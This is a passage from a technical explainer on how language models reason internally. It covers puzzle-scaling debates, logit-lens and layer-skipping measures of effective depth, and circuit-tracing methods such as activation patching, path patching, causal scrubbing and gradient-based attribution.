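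The logit lens can't show whether the model uses these values. Brauer and colleagues tested this by patching activations on a simpler task, in which the model recalls one fact and adds a given number. They copied the activations at 100 dots from a prompt about a different fact. In 13% of cases, DeepSeek V3 then gave the other prompt's answer. More often, that answer only moved up the model's ranking, typically from about 96th to 11th. The dots therefore influence the answer but aren't its only source. All these tasks have intermediate results that fit into a word or a number, and other kinds of reasoning may be harder to read.

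### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested whether models' methods for solving small puzzles also work on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules are the same for any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The researchers also used a checkers puzzle and a block-stacking puzzle. They let models write up to 64,000 tokens and used a program to check every move.

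Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at about eight, which take 255. Every reasoning model tested dropped to nearly zero accuracy beyond some puzzle size. Near that point the models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help.

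Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs that can be solved in 11 moves. They suspect that models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiments had caused many of the failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the researchers marked models wrong for not solving it. In the Tower of Hanoi, at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for only about 12 disks, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though there were too few trials for firm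 conclusions.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but stood by their main result. The solution for eight disks takes only about 2,500 tokens to write out, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. They also rejected asking for a program as a test of reasoning, because the standard code is probably in the training data. This is a good reply, since a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise that a model can answer from recall, which the puzzles were supposed to prevent.

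Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to avoid long answers, but the model still struggled with about eight disks or more. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

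A model can also know the right method but make mistakes carrying it out. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and 1,023 moves almost never. Its first mistake will typically come around move 70, however many disks there are. Such a model would be expected to show both a sudden collapse and an early first mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a Tower of Hanoi test that included a simple rule for choosing each move and randomly relabelled the disks to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed on long solutions, consistent with a build-up of small random errors. These errors needn't come from the randomness in how a model picks its words, since DeepSeek R1 also failed at eight disks with that randomness turned off.

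Occasional slips are a much less convincing explanation for failure on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, where unfamiliarity or a poor search for the solution seems more likely. Neither explanation distinguishes models from people as clearly as some critics hoped. Even Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which welcomed the Apple results, conceded that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

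Later systems have passed the limits that Shojaee and colleagues found. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that divides a task among many model calls and completed over a million steps without a mistake, about as many as the Tower of Hanoi requires with 20 disks. This shows that a system can complete very long tasks if it keeps errors from accumulating, but it is weaker evidence that one model could plan the whole solution. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested planning more directly, with 360 new tasks and a program to check the plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. The model can't have memorised the plans, because the tasks were created after it was trained.

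### What a new proof establishes

Unsolved mathematics problems go further, because nobody has an answer for the model to memorise. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple paper with models' later gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that the company used thousands of AI agents. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

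A model can't guess its way through a long proof as it could a yes-or-no question, because every step has to hold. If a computer has checked the proof, the theorem is true. If the proof is also new, the model can't have recalled the whole argument, though it may have taken individual ideas from earlier work. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, describes a clash between OpenAI and two mathematicians who had been working on the same equations.

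The check doesn't reveal how the agents found the proof. Thousands of agents can follow rough heuristics and fail, as long as one succeeds. A proof is therefore better evidence of what a system can achieve than of how reliably it reasons. A proof checker also can't judge whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole.

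### Different methods with the same answers

A test question can rule out only shortcuts that would lead to a wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues found that models did better on HANS after training on examples like those in the test. Such a model may have learned to work out who did what to whom, or just the test's 30 templates. Testing it on sentences with a new structure could help tell which, provided the training data doesn't include that structure too.

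For some pairs of methods, no test question can show which one a model used. If the symbol-by-symbol method for parity and the counting method both work for strings of up to 100 symbols, they give the same answer for all 2¹⁰⁰ of the 100-symbol strings. An examiner limited to strings this short could test every one and still not distinguish the methods.

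## How many layers an answer uses

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to measure how many of its layers an answer needed. They read off what the model would have answered at a middle layer, compare what each layer adds with what the residual stream already holds, or skip a layer and see what changes. The results suggest that the later layers of many models mostly adjust an answer that earlier layers have already shaped, but it is much less clear that this makes the answers shallow.

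### Reading a provisional answer

The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used to read hidden numbers at filler dots, comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. The lens scores the candidate tokens at an earlier layer instead of the last. In the two-layer model whose final stream is h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂, applying the lens after the first layer scores the tokens from h₀ + a₁ + m₁, as if the second layer added nothing.

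The post applied this to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, using a passage that described GPT-3 as "an autoregressive language model". After "aut", an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers changed this to "autoregressive". Early guesses were often wrong but sensible. By the middle layers, the model had usually narrowed its guesses to a few candidates, though not always in the right order.

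The lens works because layers add to a shared stream, so a given direction in it tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. This isn't guaranteed, since a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the lens would then show nonsense. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that brings the reading as close as possible to the final output. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) prefer the plain version in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* because they want to know how close the stream already is to a readable answer, not what it would become after more processing.

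Another variant, Anthropic's Jacobian lens, has had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims about it on Qwen 3.6 27B, but *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the plain logit lens did better at nearly every layer of two small GPT-2 models. The layer where an answer seems to settle therefore depends partly on which lens is used.

A simple answer can also settle late, so late settling is not a sign of many steps. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the phrase "when people say plasma" appears once in full and then again without its last word. GPT-2 only had to copy "plasma", but the word didn't reach the top of the ranking until the very last layers.

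### Comparing and skipping layers

A layer's update has a size and a direction relative to the stream it is added to. If the stream is the vector (4, 0), an update of (2, 0) strengthens what is there, (−2, 0) erases part of it, and (0, 2) adds something new. All three are half as long as the stream, but they differ in their cosine similarity with it, which is 1 for the same direction, −1 for the opposite direction and 0 for a right angle.

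To skip a layer, the experimenter passes the stream past it unchanged and runs the rest of the model as usual. They then measure how much each later layer's update changes, relative to its normal size, and how much the output probabilities change. Skipping the layer only at earlier tokens and measuring the effect on later ones shows whether the model uses that layer's output when processing later tokens or only to choose the next token.

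In 2025 Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts applied these methods to three families of open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion. In the Llama models, the updates became much smaller relative to the stream near the middle of the network and stayed small until the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later tokens, but in Llama 3.1 70B it could still change the prediction at the current token considerably. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, with substantial updates throughout the network.

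A small update can also decide an answer. If "Houston" has a logit of 10.2 and "Austin" 10.0, a late layer that adds 0.3 to "Austin" changes the answer while barely changing the residual stream. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) similarly argues that the rescaling inside transformers makes deeper layers contribute less and less, but that a layer with partly redundant output may still be computing something useful. By contrast, the first few layers matter so much that they hide differences among the rest, so *DepthBench* (2026), which skips layers and swaps pairs of them, leaves the first quarter of the layers out of its scores.

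Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use later layers for harder problems. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. For a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / 10 = 2. Equal importances would give 2.5. The researchers took 20 random examples at each level of difficulty from a set of mathematics problems and a set of multi-hop questions, and found no sign that the score rose with difficulty.

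Csordás and colleagues then looked for computations that a deep model performs and a shallow one does not. They fitted a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48, to predict the larger model's activations. If the larger model used its extra layers for new steps at the end, the maps should have predicted those layers badly. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 24 of 48 corresponded roughly to layer 14 of 28. They concluded that the larger model mostly spreads the same work over more, smaller steps.

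This comparison covers only one pair of models. It also measures the error over the whole vector, so a new intermediate result that takes up a small part of it would barely affect the fit. Extra layers do help. Across 132 models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance even after they accounted for width.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from computing an answer to refining it. Their ways of locating that layer include finding where the average cosine similarity changes from negative to positive, which means that layers switch from mainly erasing to mainly strengthening. They also look for the point where the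 gap between the logit-lens reading and the final output falls below half its maximum.

The table gives both as a share of all layers, measured on problems from the AIME mathematics contest. The "reasoning" versions are the same base models after training on long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Layers | Cosine: base | Cosine: reasoning | Lens: base | Lens: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
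| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 64% | 86% | 89% |
| 7B | 28 | 61% | 61% | 86% | 89% |
| 14B | 48 | 65% | 65% | 90% | 88% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Training on long reasoning made almost no difference to how many layers the models used. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models do better because they write more, rather than because they compute more deeply for each token. This is plausible, since each token they write allows another pass through the model.

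Hu and colleagues also describe the share as stable across model sizes and tasks. That is roughly right, although the share rises slightly with model size in the table, and the 14B base model's cosine figure rose from 58% on common-sense questions to 65% on AIME. These changes are small compared with the growth from 28 to 64 layers, so a larger model has many more layers both before and after the transition.

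The two measures place the transition at different layers. For the 14B model, the cosine measure leaves about a third of the layers for refinement and the lens measure leaves a tenth. The lens measure can also be erratic. In the 1.5B reasoning model, it put the transition 89% of the way through the layers on AIME but 7% of the way through on simpler school mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability in their measures. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses "effective depth" for a different quantity, a score of how redundant the stream is across layers, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

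### Collections of shallow networks

The idea that a deep network can work like many shallow ones goes back to Veit and colleagues, who counted the paths through image-recognition networks. They removed single blocks from a trained network with 54 blocks and found accuracy hardly changed, except for a modest drop at the few blocks that shrink the image. When they removed single layers from VGG, an older type of network with no residual stream, accuracy fell to chance. Swapping blocks in the residual network lowered accuracy only gradually.

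The path counts suggest why. Removing d of n blocks leaves a share of the paths of length x equal to "n − d choose x" divided by "n choose x". Removing 10 of the 54 blocks therefore leaves about 34% of the paths with 5 blocks, 1.5% of those with 17 and 0.04% of those with 27. The network still worked with almost none of its long paths, though its error rate was around 20%, compared with about 6% when intact.

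Veit and colleagues also kept the paths short during training by activating only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step. The resulting network did as well as one trained in full, with an error rate of 5.96% against 6.10%. They concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles, groups of models whose outputs are combined, and rely mostly on their short paths. But classifying small images may need few serial steps, so these results can't show how a language model combines two facts.

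Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that could count against this view. Each block would receive only the outputs of the previous k blocks instead of the whole stream. The smallest k that leaves the model's behaviour essentially unchanged is the effective layer horizon. A short horizon would mean that the model doesn't need paths that jump from the input straight to the last layers, and that information passes through many blocks in turn. Turner had reason to expect a limited horizon because the stream's length grows by about 5% per layer, so an update that starts at 5% of that length is only about 1% of it thirty layers later.

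Joseph Miller ran the experiment on GPT-2 XL and measured the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The loss was nearly 9 with the shortest horizon and fell towards its normal level of 3.14 as the horizon grew, most steeply between horizons of 10 and 25. GPT-2 small seemed too small to have a horizon.

Turner pointed out that longer horizons restrict fewer blocks, because blocks near the start have few earlier outputs to lose. At a horizon of 25, about half of the 48 layers are unaffected, which may be partly why the loss levels off. Testing horizons up to 20 and imposing them only from layer 20 onwards would avoid this confounder, but would leave the earlier layers untested. The experiment is modest evidence that GPT-2 XL builds on intermediate results, but it doesn't show how many steps any one prediction takes.

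### Refining, averaging or further steps

Late layers could be refining a guess, averaging out errors or carrying out further steps of a computation. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, argue for refinement. They applied the tuned lens to four models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. A common token is a reasonable guess when little context is available. Roughly 80% of these early guesses changed before the last layer.

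The model refined some tokens over more layers than others. Words such as "the" typically became the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns and verbs nearer layer 20. In correct three-token answers, Pythia's first token emerged around layer 27 of 32, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Earlier tokens can make later ones easier to predict, as "New" does for "York".

On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking within about the first half of the network, and the later layers chose between them. Gupta and colleagues checked this by taking activations from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and patching them into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one.

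Refining includes the choice between A, B, C and D, which is all that a multiple-choice test scores. In many models, the top guess can also still change late in the network. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured the layer from which a token's top guess no longer changes. In five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled only in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model.

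*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues for averaging. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues reason that if each layer built on the last to reach a higher level of abstraction, the vectors for simple tokens should stop changing early. In Pythia 410M this happened for only 0.4% of tokens, mostly the first tokens of documents. For the rest, the middle layers turned the vector by similar small angles, which were smaller in deeper models. Successive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which suggests that the layers were not taking small steps along a smooth curve.

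Under the averaging account, ℓ layers make independent estimates of the same thing, so the error of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should shrink as 1/ℓ, halving when the number of layers doubles. If the layers instead took small steps along a smooth curve, this part would typically shrink as 1/ℓ³ once training had finished. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained at many sizes, and got an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to the 1 expected from averaging than to the 3 expected from small steps.

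The fit supports the view that averaging describes most layers on most text, but it doesn't rule out further steps. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues concede that another mechanism might produce the same pattern, and that the middle layers might form several groups, with averaging inside each group. Three such groups could carry out three steps in sequence. The loss also covers every token in ordinary text, and few of those tokens require the model to combine two facts. A model could use its depth completely differently on those tokens without visibly changing the curve.

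### From an average to a single answer

Even if a model's effective depth is two-thirds of its layers, it has plenty of room for reasoning. In a 48-layer model, that is 32 layers, and going from Dallas to Texas to Austin can take as few as two components. Under the rules Tian and colleagues assumed, six layers are enough to follow at least 31 linked facts. A model with idle late layers would have unused capacity, but that wouldn't show it had skipped a step.

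Averages over a whole answer also mix hard tokens with easy ones. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the layer at which the lens reading for each token first came close to the final output. In an answer from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while tokens that followed an equals sign settled late. The final number settled earlier when the model repeated it. The researchers called a token "deep-thinking" if it settled in roughly the last 15% of layers, and found that answers with a larger share of these tokens were more often right. The correlation averaged 0.69 over eight model variants and four benchmarks.

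That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups before calculating each correlation. For Qwen3-30B on the 2024 AIME, the correlation was −0.66. An answer may also have a high share of late-settling tokens because it contains more calculation and fewer connecting words. There is better evidence that tokens differ in how late they settle than that late settling measures thought.

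Curth and colleagues avoided averaging by using questions with one-token answers. Their short stories link people in chains of two to ten family relations, as in "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model has to name the relation between two of them. In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning (14B), the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. In patching experiments, models generally began to pass information between tokens at earlier layers when the chain was longer.

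This partly contradicts the finding that difficulty makes no difference. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. The new evidence is also limited, since it covers one kind of puzzle and the models often got the longer stories wrong. But it is enough to reject the idea that models always use the same number of layers.

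The absence of such an effect wouldn't prove that a model was using a shortcut. If a model combines facts in pairs, a chain of four needs only one more round than a chain of two, and a crude average could easily miss it. Nor does using more depth show that a method is sound. Curth and colleagues trained small models on the family stories in two ways. When they updated every parameter, the answers to harder stories emerged later in the network, but accuracy dropped on stories longer than those in training. When they adjusted only the attention blocks, the answer emerged at about the same layer whatever the length, and accuracy held up on longer stories. (The longer stories may contain shortcuts of their own, because the generated families span only three generations.)

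Some researchers have tried to find out how many layers a question needs by rearranging a trained model's layers. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searched for sequences of layers, with some skipped and others repeated, that led to the right answer. Many simple inputs needed only a few layers, while harder ones often needed more layers or repeats. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reproduced this, finding that harder questions needed repeats more often in five of six models. These searches show what a model's layers can do when rearranged, not what they did when the model answered normally. A search that tries many arrangements may also find some right answers by luck.

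Most of this evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models. Gupta and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, Curth and colleagues up to 14 billion, and Hu and colleagues up to 32 billion. The layer-horizon result comes from a model with 1.5 billion. Csordás and colleagues included Llama 3.1 405B, but their depth-score tests used smaller models. The evidence excludes the closed models that do best on two-hop questions without written reasoning, such as Gemini 3 Pro, because outside researchers can't inspect their activations. The effect of difficulty in the family stories appeared mainly in the larger models, so the largest models may not use their layers the way small ones do.

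## Tracing an answer through paths and ablations

Measurements of layer use show roughly where in a model an answer settled, but not which components produced it. To find out whether a model went from Dallas to Austin directly or through Texas, researchers have to trace the answer back through individual attention heads and MLP blocks. They either divide the answer's score among the components or change a component and measure how the score changes.

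### A sentence with two names

Researchers have tried many of these methods on the same simple task, indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave sentences to complete to GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".

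They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, such as a general expectation that a name comes next. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

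### Direct contributions

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's own output raises or lowers the score. This amount is the component's share of the sum that makes up a logit, and one forward pass gives every component's share.

An invented model has two components, A and a later one, B, and a logit difference of 4.0. The input contributes 0.5 directly, A contributes 1.5 directly, and A contributes the other 2.0 through B. Direct attribution credits that 2.0 to B. It doesn't show that B depends on A, because B would get the same credit if it took its information straight from the input. If A reads the word "Dallas", its direct 1.5 could come from a memorised link to Austin, and the 2.0 could come from the route through Texas.

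### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. The researcher replaces the component's output, runs the rest of the model as usual and measures the change in the score. This takes at least one extra forward pass for each component and prompt. In the example, ablating A lowers the score by 3.5, which is the 1.5 that A contributes directly plus the 2.0 that B can no longer contribute.

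The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output on another prompt chosen at random.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones. They used mean ablation instead, taking the averages from sentences that mention three different names. The original sentences always repeat one name, and averaging over them would have preserved that useful clue. The researchers also averaged separately for each sentence template so that the replacement values kept the right grammatical information.

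Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, object to both zero and mean ablation, partly because an average may be a value the component never produces. If a component outputs +3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones, its average is 0, and nothing in training determined how later layers should respond to a 0.

Chan and colleagues also describe a model with a backup that takes over when the main component outputs zero, so zero ablation would make the main component look useless. Resampling gives the model wrong information instead of none, so the backup stays off and the score falls. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, agree about zero ablation but consider mean ablation reasonable in practice.

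### Patching from a second prompt

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect to test which components carry that difference. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet" for "is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the first again with one component's activation copied from the second. If the model now assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are", that component carries information about whether the subject is plural.

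The effect of a component is the average over many such pairs of

score with the patched activation − score without it.

After the two initial runs, testing each component takes one more run per pair. The choice of pair determines what the test can find. With this pair, the test will show no effect for a component that recognises "cabinet", however much the model uses it, because both prompts contain the word.

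### Following one route

Patching A in the invented model changes everything that A feeds into, while path patching changes only what one later component receives from A. The researcher gives B the output that A produced on another prompt and keeps A's original output everywhere else. If the other prompt carries no useful information, this removes the 2.0 that A contributes through B but keeps the 1.5 that A contributes directly. The table compares this model with one in which A contributes everything directly.

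| | Input directly | A directly | A through B | Ablating A removes | Blocking A→B removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

Ablating A gives 3.5 for both models, so it can't distinguish the short path from the long one, but blocking the route from A to B does. In a model this small, subtracting A's direct contribution from its total effect would also work. In a real model, the subtraction would show how much of A's effect is indirect, but not which of the many later components it goes through.

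The extra detail requires a lot of computation. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) say in *IPE* that the original method takes four forward passes for each edge (a direct connection between two components). Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so testing them all would take about 130,000 passes for a single pair of prompts.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, this gives

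output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

With the same prompt in all four places, the formula gives the normal output. Changing only x₃ blocks the path through f₀ and then f₁ and leaves the other three paths unchanged.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test a standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If "Nathan" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model complete a later "N" with "athan". According to the account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find what followed "N" last time. The researchers kept the original text on the paths in this account and ran a different text through all the other paths into the induction heads. In a small two-layer model, the account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through other first-layer heads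 raised this to 48.6%, which suggests that the mechanism uses many more routes than the standard account describes.

### The published circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the "Mary" answer back from the logits. An attention head has three kinds of input: a query, which determines what the current position looks for; keys, which determine how well each earlier position matches; and values, which hold the information the head copies. The researchers could patch each input separately.

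They began with the heads that directly affect the logits. Three "name mover" heads in the tenth and eleventh layers attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it to the output. Their queries depend on four earlier S-inhibition heads, which steer their attention away from "John". The S-inhibition heads receive the position of the repeated name from heads active at the second "John". Some of those heads detect the repetition themselves, while others are induction heads that rely on earlier heads to record, at each token, which token came before it.

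The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group lowers the score of the right answer, and another takes over if the name movers are ablated, an example of self-repair. The longest chain goes through four heads, so the model needs more than a direct association to produce the answer. The paths may be longer, because Wang and colleagues didn't trace the MLP blocks separately.

The circuit follows a simple rule: find the name that appears twice and choose the other one. This rule gives no answer if both names appear twice. When the researchers inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. Tracing the answer led the researchers to a case where the model's nearly perfect score would drop, although they acknowledge that someone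 could have found it without the circuit.

### Why path contributions do not simply add

The invented model assumes that the paths' contributions add up. In a real model they may not, because MLP blocks are not linear. Suppose that two paths, a and b, each bring an input of 1 to the same unit, and compare two kinds of unit:

- A threshold unit outputs only the part of its input above 1. Its response is 0 to a alone, 0 to b alone and 1 to both together.
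- A capped unit outputs its input up to a maximum of 1. Its response is 1 to a alone, 1 to b alone and still 1 to both together.

Removing either of the threshold unit's two paths reduces its output from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2. The capped unit loses its output only when both paths are removed. Removing one at a time changes nothing, so its two effects add up to 0.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, write the difference as a separate term:

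MLP(a + b) = MLP(a) + MLP(b) + compensation

The compensation is +1 for the threshold unit and −1 for the capped unit. It comes from the combination of paths, and any rule for dividing it between a and b is a convention. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes a related distinction. If one treats the model as linear around a given prompt, the contributions of different paths add up even where the paths share edges. The effects of ablation don't add up, because ablating a component changes what the remaining ones compute.

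### Testing a whole explanation

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of both which paths matter and what each component represents. The researcher writes the explanation as a simplified diagram and matches its parts to components of the model. If the explanation is right, the researcher should be able to replace a component's activation with one from any other prompt, without much effect on the model's behavior, as long as both prompts have the same value for the feature the component is supposed to represent.

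In an example from Chan and colleagues, the input is a list of numbers, and component A supposedly represents whether the first number is greater than 3. If the list starts with 8, replacing A's activation with its activation for a list starting with 5 should therefore work just as well. The algorithm chooses such replacements at random, working back from the output to the input, and replaces anything the explanation treats as irrelevant with its value on an arbitrary prompt.

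The researcher then compares the resulting loss with the model's normal loss and with its loss when the answers are shuffled. If these are 2.0, 1.0 and 5.0, the explanation recovers (5.0 − 2.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 75% of the loss. The test requires a precise explanation beforehand and many sampled runs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that passing it doesn't prove the explanation correct.

Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning on a smaller scale to test their suspicion that the heads active at the second "John" pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, the score hardly changed. When they changed the position information, the score fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Ablating the heads would have shown that the heads mattered, but not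 what information they passed on.

### Necessary, sufficient and faithful

A circuit is sufficient for an answer if it still produces the answer when everything else is ablated. It is necessary if the model fails without it. Researchers often measure sufficiency as faithfulness:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's score on the task, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the score with every component ablated. In the invented model, m(M) is 4.0 and m(∅) is 0.5, the part of the score that comes directly from the input.

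| Circuit | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 | 1 |
| A only | 2.0 | 1.5 / 3.5 = 0.43 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0 |

B alone has a faithfulness of 0, yet ablating it halves the model's score, because B contributes to the score only when A is present. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the score.

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reached 87% of the model's performance, but they divided the circuit's logit difference of 3.10 by the model's 3.56 without subtracting a baseline. By that method, A alone would get 50% instead of 43%.

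A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. If either of two circuits can produce the answer alone, each has a faithfulness of 1, and the model can still answer if it loses one of them. This matters for shallow answers because the two circuits may have different lengths. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes a search for the layers needed to recall a fact, which removes layers until it can remove no more, and notes that the same fact may have several minimal paths of different lengths. Finding a short path that suffices therefore doesn't show that the model relied only on that path.

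Researchers can check for a missed route by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the faithfulness formula to what remains, and the result should be close to 0 if the circuit includes every route. Wang and colleagues used a harder test. They removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compared the scores. For some sets of heads, the gap was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. This shows that their circuit can do most of the task but doesn't include everything the model can use.

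### Estimating effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge without patching them one by one. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and then makes a backward pass, which calculates how steeply the loss changes with each component's input. The estimate for an edge is

(activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × slope

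This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges together.

The slope can mislead if it changes a lot as the input moves further. Suppose the capped unit has an input of 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Patching would lower its output from 1 to 0. But the slope at 2 is zero, because a small change there has no effect, so EAP estimates an effect of zero.

Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG, which averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. With five points, the inputs to the capped unit are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the estimated effect is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true −1. In practice, five points were enough, so the method needs about five times as many backward passes as EAP.

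They compared the methods on six simple tasks with GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's overall, and far more faithful on some tasks. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had missed the essential edge from the input to the first MLP block. But on indirect object identification, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those based on patching quickly passed 0.8. Researchers can use the gradient methods to narrow down the candidate edges, then patch those that remain.

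### Relevance propagation

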